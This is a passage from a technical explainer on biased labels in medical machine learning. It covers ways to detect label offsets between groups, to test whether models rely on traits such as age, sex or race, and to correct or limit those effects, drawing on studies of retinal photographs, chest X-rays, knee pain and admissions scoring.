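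The difficulty is clearer in a second test, on deaths in a US health survey. The difference between Black and White participants was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five, and Gulamali and colleagues considered the five-year label less biased. But a death is harder to misrecord than a diagnosis, so the difference may reflect what people die of and when. The two labels also measure different outcomes. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot establish the cause of a difference, and that a developer who finds a distorted label will need new gold-standard labels.

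Confident learning flags individual labels that contradict a model's confident predictions. Parikh and colleagues adapted it to image segmentation, where annotators outline an object and each pixel inside the outline gets a positive label. They split the images into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four, so no model is used to check labels it was trained on. The threshold for each class is the average probability the models give that class on pixels labelled with it. They treat a pixel's label as suspect if a model predicts the opposite class with a probability above that opposite class's threshold.

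They then calculate each group's error rate, the number of suspect pixels relative to the size of the outlined object. They also compare the number of suspect pixels inside the annotators' outlines with the number outside. Many inside suggest that the outlines are too large, and many outside suggest that they are too small.

They tested this on the face photographs in which they had shrunk some of the women's outlines. The suspect rate for women rose from 3.1% with no shrinking to 9.3% when they shrank a quarter of the women's outlines and 15.0% when they shrank half. For men it stayed between 2.7% and 3.3%. The method also correctly identified the women's outlines as too small. Ordinary accuracy scores were misleading. When the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women measured on the recorded labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose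 from 5.5 to 17.0.

When every woman's outline was too small, the warning signal weakened because the models had learned to predict smaller outlines for women, and their predictions no longer contradicted the labels. Confident learning can find errors that are inconsistent with the rest of a group's labels, but a group-wide offset looks like a real characteristic of the group. Many of the offsets in laboratory values and costs are closer to this group-wide kind.

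A high suspect rate can have causes other than label errors. On photographs of skin lesions, the rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before Parikh and colleagues added any errors. Worse labels could explain the difference, but so could lesions that are harder to outline or a model that performs worse on darker skin. Parikh and colleagues recommend having experts verify a subset of the images.

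*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) looks for the training examples that contribute most to a model's mistakes on test cases. The method flagged labels that the researchers had flipped in sets of handwritten digits and chest X-rays. But it relies on the test labels to identify mistakes, so errors in those labels can make its results unreliable.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, propose a "Data Bias Profile" that measures several kinds of bias from the dataset alone. They developed it by flipping labels in seven well-known datasets and treating the original labels as correct. One is COMPAS, whose original labels have the problem that Fogliato and colleagues describe. Even if a method detects the flipped labels, it may miss errors that were already in the data.

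### What a small checked sample adds

Even a few verified cases can distinguish between explanations that any number of proxy labels would leave unresolved. In the worked example, 60% of the people with the code in group 2 are sick if the code is biased, and 88% are sick if the disease is simply more common there. Experts who examined 30 of these people would expect to find about 18 sick in the first case and about 26 in the second.

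*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) checked a widely used label in this way. A program had read radiologists' reports and marked some X-rays as "No Finding", meaning nothing abnormal. A radiologist reread 1,200 of these reports, about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic group, and agreed with the program only 64.1% of the time. The label's accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did by age. It was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

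The radiologist saw only the text of the reports, so the check covers the program's errors but not errors by the doctors who wrote the reports. Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's scores with three second measures: survival to discharge, a hospital stay of at most ten days, and a stay of at most seven days after the X-ray. They calculated 95% intervals for each group's curve by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test patients at random many times and recalculating the result each time. The curves did not differ significantly between groups on the original label, but they differed clearly by age on length of stay.

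This does not show how much of the age difference comes from the label. Older patients may stay longer for reasons unrelated to anything on an X-ray, so length of stay is a poor second measure for comparing age groups. The radiologist's check is better evidence that the label is less reliable for the oldest patients, although their other illnesses also make their reports harder to classify.

Expert labels can also show that part of a performance gap between groups is real. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* used breast MRI scans with tumour outlines from both radiologists and an automated system. A model's overlap with the automated outlines differed by 0.056 between its best and worst age groups. The gap was 0.040 against the radiologists' outlines, so the automated labels inflated it by 40%. The smaller gap persisted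 when the researchers gave each age group the same number of hard cases. Tumours in the youngest women were larger and more varied, which may make them harder to outline.

Reviewers often examine every patient with a positive label and only a few with a negative one, which can make the label seem to catch more sick people than it does. In group 1 of the worked example, 200 of the 1,000 people are sick, and 180 of those have the code. If reviewers check everyone with the code and a random tenth of the rest, they will find the 180 and about 2 of the 20 sick people without it. Dividing 180 by 182 gives a catch rate of 99%, but the true rate is 90%. Counting each reviewed person without the code ten times corrects this. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) found substantial errors of this kind in simulations, and weighting cases according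 to their chance of review removed nearly all of them. If reviewers check different shares of each group, the error can also create a false gap between groups.

Developers can estimate group gaps more precisely by combining a small checked sample with unchecked records. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) use the checked cases to learn, separately for each group, how the true condition relates to a model's score and to details such as age and insurance. They then estimate the condition for everyone else and calculate the group gaps from those estimates. In one audit, they had verified depression labels for 872 hospital patients and none for another 28,766. The method cut the variance of the estimated gaps between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5%, which made the 872 labels as informative as about 1,540 labels used alone. Neither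 the gap in detection rates nor the gap in false alarms was statistically significant.

The method requires the developer to choose the checked cases at random, either from all patients or within each group. Its confidence intervals can also be unreliable when the sample is very small. In a simulation with 100 checked cases, about 40 of them from the smallest group, its 95% intervals contained the true gap less than 95% of the time, as did those of the standard method.

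## Testing what a trained model relies on

When a label contains a group offset, a model can fit it better by recognising the group, but a developer still has to test whether a particular model does so. The tests range from a regression that takes minutes to a procedure that requires training more than a hundred networks. They detect reliance on a group trait, which isn't always a fault. For example, a model may rightly use age if a disease really is more common in older people.

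The network that predicted testosterone from photographs of the back of the eye is a good example, because Gerrits and colleagues ran several of these tests on it. They had 12,000 photographs of 3,000 people in Qatar, four for each person, and kept a fifth of the people for testing. They also trained networks to predict HbA1c, blood pressure and other measurements from the same photographs. They scored each network by its R²:

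R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the measurement)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and guessing the average for everyone gives 0. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

### A baseline that uses only age and sex

The easiest test is to predict the label from age and sex alone and compare the accuracy with the model's. Gerrits and colleagues did this with linear regression. For testosterone, the regression had a higher R² than the network's 0.54, so a clinic would get better estimates from a patient's age and sex than from the photographs. For HbA1c, the network did better than the regression, with an R² of 0.34.

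A rough calculation shows why it is hard to predict testosterone better than sex alone does. Testosterone in the sample averaged 7.9 nmol/L, with a standard deviation of 9.3, and 41% of the participants were men. If the women averaged about 1 nmol/L, the men must have averaged about 18. Guessing 1 for every woman and 18 for every man would then give an R² of about 0.79.

The baseline needs to be flexible enough for a fair comparison, because a weak baseline makes the model look better than it is. For example, a linear regression with one term for age and one for sex can't represent a hormone level that falls with age only in men.

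A model that beats a baseline using only age and sex may still rely on them for part of its accuracy. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) tested glaucoma classifiers on 6,713 eye photographs. Age and sex alone gave an AUC of 0.63, and a classifier that used the photographs reached 0.83. When Sharma removed information about age and sex from the classifier's inputs and retrained it, its AUC fell by 0.022.

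### Performance within each group

If a developer tests a model only on men, recognising sex can't improve its score. The developer doesn't need to retrain the model for this test, only to know which group each test patient belongs to. Gerrits and colleagues divided their test patients into age bands and calculated R² within each band.

| Measurement | Under 30 | 30 to 38 | 39 to 49 | 50 and over | Everyone |
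|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testosterone | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| HbA1c | −0.14 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

For HbA1c and blood pressure, R² is lower in every age band than in the whole sample, which suggests that some of the networks' accuracy came from age differences between patients. For testosterone, R² barely changes, because every age band contains both men and women. A developer who divided the patients only by age would miss the testosterone network's reliance on sex.

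R² can also fall within a group even when the model is equally accurate there, because the formula divides the squared error by the variance of the measurement, and a single group usually varies less than the whole population. Suppose a device measures testosterone with a typical error of 5 nmol/L in everyone, without using sex. Its R² would be 1 − 25/86, or about 0.71, in the whole sample, but 1 − 25/36, or about 0.31, among men with a standard deviation of 6 nmol/L.

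Developers should report the absolute error in each group, along with the standard deviation of that group's measured values, as well as R². Absolute error alone can also mislead. A model that gives every woman the average for women will have a small error in nmol/L because women's testosterone values are close together, yet it can't tell which women have high testosterone. Gerrits and colleagues report an average absolute error of 3.76 nmol/L for testosterone and 0.61 percentage points for HbA1c across the whole test set, but their main tables give only R² for the separate groups.

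For a model that sorts patients into sick and healthy, a more serious limitation of AUC within each group is that it cannot detect a constant shift in a group's scores. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, took a model that detects fluid around the lungs and added a constant to every female patient's score on the log-odds scale. Adding 1 on this scale turns a predicted probability of 30% into 54%. The AUC among women did not change, because their ranking stayed the same. AUC within each group would also miss a constant group offset that a model had learned from its label, so a developer also needs to compare how often the model flags sick people, and how often it flags healthy people, in each group at the cut-off the clinic will use.

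Differences in those rates can come from the mix of patients in the test set. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined a model that marks X-rays as having no abnormality. In one hospital's data, it wrongly cleared 25% of Black patients' abnormal X-rays and 19% of White patients'. After they resampled the test set so that racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, the figures were 21% and 20%. But for fluid around the lungs, false alarms remained less common in Black patients (16% against 22%).

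A developer who has only a model's scores can also check whether they rise with age among people labelled healthy. Sharma did this with 420 eye photographs in which the glaucoma patients were older than the healthy people. The correlation between glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes was 0.26. The people whose healthy eyes had the ten highest scores were on average 15 years older than those with the ten lowest, but the shape of the optic disc, the main sign of glaucoma, looked similar in both groups. A correlation like this could also arise if undiagnosed disease were more common among the older people labelled healthy.

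Developers should repeat the check whenever they train the model further. When Sharma fine-tuned the underlying image model on these photographs, the AUC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation with age rose to between 0.47 and 0.50. On the larger set of 6,713 photographs, where age was only weakly related to glaucoma, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15.

### Retraining on one group

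A model trained on both sexes may not learn to use subtle signs of testosterone because sex is much easier to detect. A developer can train a new model on one sex only to find out whether the photographs contain such signs. The new model will have fewer training examples, which by itself lowers accuracy, so the developer also needs a control model trained on a sample of both sexes of about the same size.

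Gerrits and colleagues trained one set of networks on women, one on men and one on a random half of the full training data.

| Measurement | Everyone | Random half | Women only | Men only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testosterone | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Relative fat mass | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| HbA1c | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Age | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Halving the data lowered the R² for testosterone by only 0.06, so sample size explains little of the drop to 0.03 and 0.04. This control was tested on both sexes, however, so it does not account for testosterone varying less within each sex. That narrower variation would lower R² somewhat even if the original network had never used sex.

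Given the other evidence, the best explanation is that the original network relied on sex. The single-sex networks predicted testosterone hardly better than the average for that sex did, even though their training could focus on whatever signs of testosterone the photographs contain. Predictions from age and sex alone were more accurate than the original network's. Gerrits and colleagues also considered whether a network might instead predict sex from the visible effects of testosterone. They think this less likely because their networks predicted sex much more accurately than testosterone.

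The results for HbA1c were different. The women-only network did slightly better than the control, and the men-only network still reached an R² of 0.16. Part of the men-only network's shortfall may come from having less data, since men supplied 41% of the photographs and the control used half. Separate controls matched to the number of photographs from each sex would show whether it does.

The single-sex networks could still use age. But the HbA1c network also outperformed the regression that used age and sex, and it was still somewhat accurate among people in their thirties and forties. Gerrits and colleagues conclude that the photographs contain some information about HbA1c beyond age and sex.

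### Balancing the groups in training

Splitting the data by age is less practical because each narrow age band contains few people. A developer can instead train one model on people of all ages, choosing the examples so that age no longer predicts the label. If this model is much less accurate than the original, the original probably relied on age.

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, used this approach to study how models predict race from echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). They trained models to distinguish White from non-White patients and varied how strongly race correlated with sex in the training data. The datasets ranged from one in which half of each racial group were men to one in which all the White patients were men and all the non-White patients were women. The team repeated the experiment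 with age above or below 65 in place of sex, and kept the number of training videos the same throughout.

With men and women balanced, the AUC for predicting race was 0.57. It rose as sex or age became more imbalanced, approaching 0.84 for sex and 0.85 for age, about the same as when the models predicted sex or age directly. The lowest AUC for race in these experiments was 0.53. Changing the racial mix had little effect on predictions of sex and age, whose AUCs stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. The models had apparently learned to predict race mainly by recognising sex or age.

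Other differences between patients may contribute to race prediction in ordinary data. At one of the two hospitals, a simple model that used only patients' other diagnoses, such as heart failure and kidney disease, distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62. This explanation fits chest X-rays less well, because recorded diseases predicted race far less accurately than the images did.

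The test set needs balancing too. A model that has learned only to recognise sex will predict race well if White patients in the test set are mostly men, but will do no better than guessing if both racial groups have the same share of men. The high AUCs in the echocardiogram experiments imply that the test videos were imbalanced in a similar way to the training videos.

Sharma balanced the training and test data for the 420 eye photographs by pairing each glaucoma eye with a healthy eye from someone within two years of the patient's age. This excluded most of the data, leaving only 79 pairs. Age and sex then predicted glaucoma no better than chance, but classifiers trained on the photographs still reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had learned real signs of the disease.

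Balancing groups on a biased label can make them less alike. In the earlier worked example, 20% of each group is sick, but more of group 2 have the diagnosis code. If a developer drops coded patients from group 2 until the code is equally common in both groups, only about 15% of the remaining group 2 patients are sick.

### Editing group cues in the input

A developer can change the inputs instead of the training data and check whether the predictions change. With text, this can be as simple as swapping names and pronouns, as in the admissions audit. Images are harder to edit this way because group cues may be spread across the whole picture.

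Cropping an image sometimes removes most of the cues to a patient's race. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, studied heart scans of 218 Black and 218 White people matched for age and sex. A classifier identified race correctly from 95.9% of the full scans, but from only 55.4% after they cropped the images tightly around the heart. Accuracy was still 91.3% when they blurred only the heart, so most of the cues lay outside it, probably in body fat and imaging artefacts.

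Lee and colleagues then trained models on the cropped scans to outline the heart. The accuracy gap between Black and White people shrank but remained statistically significant. Either the cropped scans still contained some cues, or the gap also had another cause.

When cropping isn't possible, a developer can use a second AI model to generate versions of an image with a different apparent age or sex. Ibrahim and colleagues made 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90. They measured how often the tested model's diagnosis changed between the original and an edited version, which they call the flip rate. Calculating the flip rate doesn't require knowing which patients are sick.

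They checked the measure on models they had deliberately biased by removing most men with fluid around the lungs and most women without it from the training data. On X-rays from a different hospital, the flip rate was 15.8% for the most biased of these models and 14.3% for the ordinary model. A model similarly biased by age reached 17.4%. The ordinary model's rate is high enough that it may partly reflect flaws in the edited images, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without a comparison.

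Test results are unreliable if the image editor changes more than the intended trait. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) gives examples in which four existing methods added signs of fluid in the lungs to an X-ray and also changed the patient's apparent race or age. If an editor made the reverse error and changed signs of disease while editing age, the model being tested would appear to rely on age even if it responded only to the signs of disease.

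As a control, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) compared edited images with images altered at random without a generator. It tested reliance on the direction from which the X-ray was taken, not on a group trait. As that direction became a better predictor of disease in the training data, accuracy on the edited images fell towards chance, while accuracy on the originals declined more slowly.

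### Why decoding a trait does not show that a model uses it

A new final layer can often predict a group trait from the internal features of a frozen disease model, as Banerjee and colleagues showed with race. Researchers call this encoding. The features contain the information, but the original final layer may not use it.

Suppose a model has two features, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently and by the same amount. The disease score is x₁ + x₂, while x₁ − x₂ identifies the patient's sex. A new final layer could recover sex perfectly by computing x₁ − x₂, but the disease score is uncorrelated with sex. Glocker and colleagues likewise conclude that being able to decode a trait is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses it.

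Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 X-rays to measure separately how much six image models encode patient characteristics and how much they use them. To measure use, the researchers removed the part of the features that a linear model could use to predict a characteristic, retrained the final layer, and measured the drop in accuracy at detecting ten findings.

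| Trait | AUC for decoding it | Average loss of AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to decode, but removing it reduced performance the most. How strongly a trait was associated with a finding in the data accounted for about half of the variation in these losses. Performance could still differ between groups when the loss was small. When Kim and colleagues removed race from the features, the AUC gap between racial groups fell only from 0.071 to 0.070.

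Evidence is mixed on whether stronger encoding of demographics goes with larger performance gaps. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that MIT researchers found that X-ray models that encoded demographics more strongly tended to have larger accuracy gaps between groups. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compared traits within one model and found the opposite pattern. Sex was the easiest to decode, followed by age and then race, but the performance gap was smallest for sex and largest for race.

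Removing a trait can lower accuracy even if the model did not use the trait as a shortcut. Ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, so removing signs of age can also remove signs of glaucoma. Sharma separated the two explanations by repeating the removal on sick and healthy patients of the same age and sex. Among these patients, a shortcut through age or sex no longer helps, so accuracy should fall only if the removal also takes out real signs of disease.

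Removing age and sex lowered AUC by between 0.008 and 0.090 in all 12 combinations of image model and disease that Sharma tested. After matching on age and sex, no loss exceeded about 0.005, the smallest the test could reliably detect, which suggests the models were using age and sex as shortcuts. Matching on age alone left a small loss in four combinations that looked like real biology, but it disappeared once Sharma also matched on sex.

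This kind of removal prevents only linear models from recovering the attribute. After Kim and colleagues removed sex from the features, a small neural network could still recover it with an AUC of 0.97.

### Shortcut testing

The most resource-intensive test changes how strongly a model encodes a trait and measures whether the model's fairness changes too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* for traits such as age, which can be both a real cause of disease and a shortcut. They define a shortcut as an effect of the trait that makes the model less fair without improving its performance much.

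Brown and colleagues gave a disease model a second output that predicts age. Both outputs share internal features, and the developer controls how the age output changes those features during training. A positive setting tends to increase the information about age in the features, and a negative one tends to reduce it. Brown and colleagues trained five networks at each of 25 settings, or 125 networks for one disease.

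They then measured how strongly each network encodes age and how fair it is. To measure encoding, they froze the network's features and trained a new layer to predict age from them. In the chest X-ray data, a network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, and guessing the mean age was wrong by 13.6, so useful settings should produce errors that cover most of the range between these figures. To measure fairness, they estimated how quickly the chances of a correct detection and of a false alarm change with age. If networks that encode age more strongly are consistently less fair, the model is using age as a shortcut.

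Brown and colleagues tried this on a public set of chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the disease. Patients with the disease were on average three years older than those without it. Models that encoded age more strongly were less fair, but the rank correlation was only 0.22 (p = 0.016). When they dropped patients from the training data to widen the age gap to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they made the ages in the two classes roughly equal, the correlation was not significant, and the AUC was as high as with the original data.

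These experiments also show that how well a network encodes age is, by itself, weak evidence of how much it relies on age. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with age-prediction errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on the balanced data and by 47% per decade in networks trained on the data with the wide age gap.

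In a second set of X-rays, the method showed that models detecting an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

A model that detects acne in skin photographs gave a less clear result. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, the model encoded age, and it missed more cases in older people. The correlation between age encoding and unfairness was 0.18 and not significant (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause, and suggest that acne may look different or be labeled less accurately in older people. But 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays, so the acne result does not rule out a weak shortcut.

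The method detects whether a shortcut exists but doesn't measure how much harm it does. Fairness estimates from small groups can be too noisy to show a relation. Like any test scored on the recorded label, the method also needs a second measure to detect a group offset.

The table lists the tests in rough order of cost.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Age-and-sex baseline | Whether age and sex alone predict the label as well as the model does | That a model which beats the baseline ignores age and sex |
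| Performance within each group | Whether the model can rank or measure people of the same group | A constant offset, if the developer checks only AUC; the cause of a low R², without absolute error and the group's spread |
| Removing the trait from frozen features | Whether a linear final layer depends on the trait | Whether the loss is a shortcut or shared biology, without matched patients; use of the trait by non-linear models |
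| Retraining on one group | Whether the inputs predict the label when that trait is constant | Reliance on other traits; the effect of sample size, without a matched control |
| Balancing the groups | Whether accuracy survives when the trait no longer predicts the label | Reliance on traits left unbalanced; equal disease rates, if the label is biased |
| Editing group cues | Whether predictions change when the apparent trait changes | Reliance on cues the edit leaves in place; reliance at all, if the edit also changes signs of disease |
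| Shortcut testing | Whether fairness depends on how strongly the model encodes the trait | The size of the harm; label bias, if the errors are counted against the same label |

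## Correcting a biased label or limiting its effect

A developer who finds a group offset in a label can replace the label, correct it, or limit how much of the offset reaches the model. Replacing the label requires new data on the target condition, and correcting it requires the label's error rates in each group. A developer who has neither can still change the model's inputs, but has to rely on assumptions they can't check against the label.

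### Choosing a better label

In the care-management case, the hospital's records already listed patients' chronic conditions, which could have supplied a better label than cost. Sometimes the better label comes from patients' own reports. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and dates from decades-old studies of white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grades miss some of the painful damage.

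In 2021, researchers tested the second explanation by training a network to predict patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades. They used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running US study, and a pain score from 0 to 100 for each knee. They compared Black patients with other patients among 1,295 people whose X-rays the network had not seen.

| Comparison | Gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained |
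|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points | |
| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Patients with the same network score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure is 33% to 56%. The choice of measure could affect who gets surgery, since patients with higher grades are more likely to have a knee replaced. If surgeons considered only knees with both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify using the grades and 22% using the network's score, with the same total number of knees classed as severe under each measure.

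Reported pain can also differ between groups for reasons other than knee damage. If stress makes Black patients' pain worse at the same level of damage, a network that recognises race from the X-ray could learn to add the difference, and its score would then explain part of the gap without the network detecting any damage. The researchers showed that the score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and that it predicted pain better than the grades did within each group. The network had therefore learned more than race, but these checks don't show how much of the 43% came from recognising race.

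In a more informative experiment, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn from examples that Black patients report more pain. Its score still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large samples that included Black patients. The researchers attribute the improvement to the more diverse training data, which may have contained kinds of damage that are rare in other patients. Some of the improvement could also come from the networks learning to give Black patients higher pain scores regardless of damage.

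Networks can find misleading patterns in these X-rays. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health used the same collection to train models that "predicted" with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The pain network held up reasonably well on recruitment sites left out of its training, where it explained an average of 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grades.

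New labels are often too expensive to collect for a whole training set. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting them for a subset of people in that case. Even if the subset is too small to train a model, a developer can use it to compare models trained on the proxy label.

### Correcting for known error rates

A checked subset can also provide the label's error rates. The developer needs two for each group: the sensitivity, which is the share of sick people with a positive label, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of healthy people with one. The true rate of disease is then

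true rate = (label rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the worked example, the diagnosis code has a false-positive rate of 5% in group 1 and 15% in group 2, so

group 1: (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 0.20

group 2: (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20

The correction recovers the true rate of 20% in both groups. It also works on individual predictions, but only if the hospital knows each patient's group.

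Wang and colleagues instead build the correction into training, so that the model needs the group only while it learns. During training, a model receives a penalty, called the loss, for each wrong prediction. Let L(1) be the loss on a prediction if the person is sick and L(0) the loss if the person is healthy. With sensitivity s and false-positive rate f for the person's group, the corrected losses are

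positive label: [(1 − f) × L(1) − (1 − s) × L(0)] / (s − f)

negative label: [s × L(0) − f × L(1)] / (s − f)

For group 2, the corrected losses are 1.13 L(1) − 0.13 L(0) for a positive label and 1.20 L(0) − 0.20 L(1) for a negative one. Of the healthy people in group 2, 85% have a negative label and 15% a positive one. When the loss is averaged over these people, the L(1) terms cancel and leave L(0), the loss the developer would have used with correct labels. For sick people, the L(0) terms cancel in the same way and leave L(1).

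The method assumes that label errors depend only on a person's group and true condition. That fails if, for example, the code misses mild cases more often than severe ones, or if people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to have the code recorded than others in their group. The method also requires the sensitivity, s, to be greater than the false-positive rate, f. When the two are close, the correction magnifies small errors. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, an error of one percentage point in the label rate becomes five points in the corrected rate.

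Correcting with the wrong error rates can do as much harm as not correcting at all. If the developer thinks the false-positive rate in group 2 is 20% instead of 15%, the formula gives a disease rate of 14%, and group 2 appears healthier than group 1. Using the average false-positive rate for both groups is also a mistake. At that rate, 10%, the corrected disease rates are 15% and 25%, so the gap grows from eight points in the raw labels to ten.

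Measuring the error rates precisely enough takes a large sample. If a developer checks 100 healthy people in group 2 and finds that 15 have the code, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 8% to 22%. The corrected disease rate could then range from 12% to 27%. With 1,000 healthy people, the range for the disease rate narrows to about 18% to 22%.

Wang and colleagues also give a procedure for estimating the error rates from the training data. Any such procedure needs an added assumption, because the labels in the worked example are equally consistent with biased codes and with a real difference in disease. Their second loss function requires only the difference s − f for each group, but it is exactly equivalent to training on correct labels only if half the people in each group are sick.

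Some developers leave the labels uncorrected and require the model to perform equally well against them in each group, which can make matters worse. Suppose a model catches 80% of sick people and flags 10% of healthy people in both groups of the worked example. It flags 67% of the people with the code in group 1 but only 52% in group 2, where more of the codes are wrong. To make these figures match, a developer would have to flag more people in group 2 or fewer in group 1, and the model would no longer treat equally sick people alike.

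Wang and colleagues showed this harm on Adult, a standard dataset of US census records. They flipped 30% of the women's labels at random and required the model to have equal detection rates for men and women. Accuracy for men, whose labels were all correct, fell from 80% to 73%, and their false-positive rate rose from 47% to 84%. Accuracy for women fell from 92% to 88%.

### Leaving out inputs

A developer without error rates can sometimes reduce the damage by removing an input. The theorem by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, mentioned earlier, gives the exact effect of adding one or more inputs to a model that predicts the proxy label as well as its inputs allow:

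change in error on the target = reduction in error on the label − 2C

Errors here are mean squared errors. C is the average covariance between the larger model's predictions and the target among people with the same original inputs. The larger model's better fit to the label therefore raises its error on the target, unless its predictions also follow the target closely enough. In the worked example, C is zero, so adding the group raised the error on the disease by exactly as much as it lowered the error on the label.

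Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler rule for a single input that enters the model linearly. A developer should drop the input if, among people who are otherwise alike, its correlations with the label and the target have opposite signs, or if it is uncorrelated with the target. In the earlier arrest example, neighbourhood is such an input if it has little effect on behaviour.

When both correlations have the same sign, the formula implies that an input helps only if its true effect is more than half its effect on the label. Suppose people in a heavily policed area are 10 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than people elsewhere of the same age and record. Including the area improves predictions of reoffending only if they are also more than five points more likely to reoffend. The developer can calculate the difference in rearrest from the data but has to estimate or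 assume the difference in reoffending.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on the synthetic version of the care-management data, where the chronic-condition count can stand in for the target. They trained two models to predict costs. One used all 150 available inputs, and the other used only the 128 that describe current health, leaving out past spending, age, sex and race. The smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year and selected more Black patients, whatever the number of places in the programme.

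The commercial algorithm never used race, so its manufacturer could not have achieved all of this gain. The experiment also removed several inputs at once, so it doesn't show how much each one mattered. Past spending probably mattered, since it is the biased label measured a year earlier. The remaining inputs can still reflect access to care.

When nobody can measure the target, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions and checking which inputs help in most of them. They advise particular caution with inputs that have no direct bearing on the risk, because these usually add little accuracy in predicting the target and can widen gaps between groups.

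### Changing the inputs

Dropping individual inputs doesn't work for text embeddings or images, in which information about the group is spread across many numbers. Isley and colleagues compared four alternatives on the master's applications whose scores they had biased in favour of men. All four used the biased labels for training. The table includes the results of their audit.

| Method | What the developer does | Audit gap between male and female versions |
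|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Replaces names, pronouns and other explicit cues with neutral ones | None, by construction |
| Orthogonalisation | Removes the correlation between each embedding feature and gender | Moderate |
| Marginalisation | Scores both versions of each application and averages them | None, by construction |
| Rubric | Trains only on criteria that experts consider relevant | Close to zero |

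Redaction fails because it removes only the cues the developer thought of. As noted earlier, gender can still be predicted from the remaining cues (AUC 81.3%), so a model can favour men and still pass the audit.

Orthogonalisation has the opposite problem, because it removes too much. If the features contained no information about gender, men and women would make up the same shares of the admitted class as of the applicants. Suppose half the applicants are women but women account for 60% of the strongest fifth. A perfectly orthogonalised model would still admit a class of about half women, and some stronger women would lose places to weaker men. The method can't separate real group differences from those caused by biased labels. In the experiment, it produced a class with lower original scores than the rubric did. Isley and colleagues add that the method might count as illegal gender balancing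 under US law.

Marginalisation did better overall than redaction and orthogonalisation, but it had a less obvious flaw. Even a model trained on the original scores slightly favoured the female versions of applications. If the male version of an application scores 13.00 and the female version 13.64, an equal-weight average gives both 13.32, so every woman loses about a third of a point and every man gains as much. The adjustment looks fair in the audit, but it removes a difference that probably compensated for information missing from the embeddings. Compared with the rubric models, marginalised models admitted substantially fewer women and a much less academically prepared class.

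The researchers worked with admissions officers to define a rubric of 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses, years of work experience and the strength of each recommendation. A language model then extracted these from every application. The rubric left out gender, and a model could predict gender from it with an AUC of only 61.7%. Because models trained on the rubric had little information about gender, they couldn't reproduce much of the offset in the labels. They selected the most gender-balanced classes, with the highest original scores, at every level of bias.

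Adding the embeddings to the rubric improved predictions of the biased scores but worsened predictions of the original scores, as the theorem on extra inputs implies. Officers based their scores almost entirely on things the rubric covers, so the embeddings added little except information about gender.

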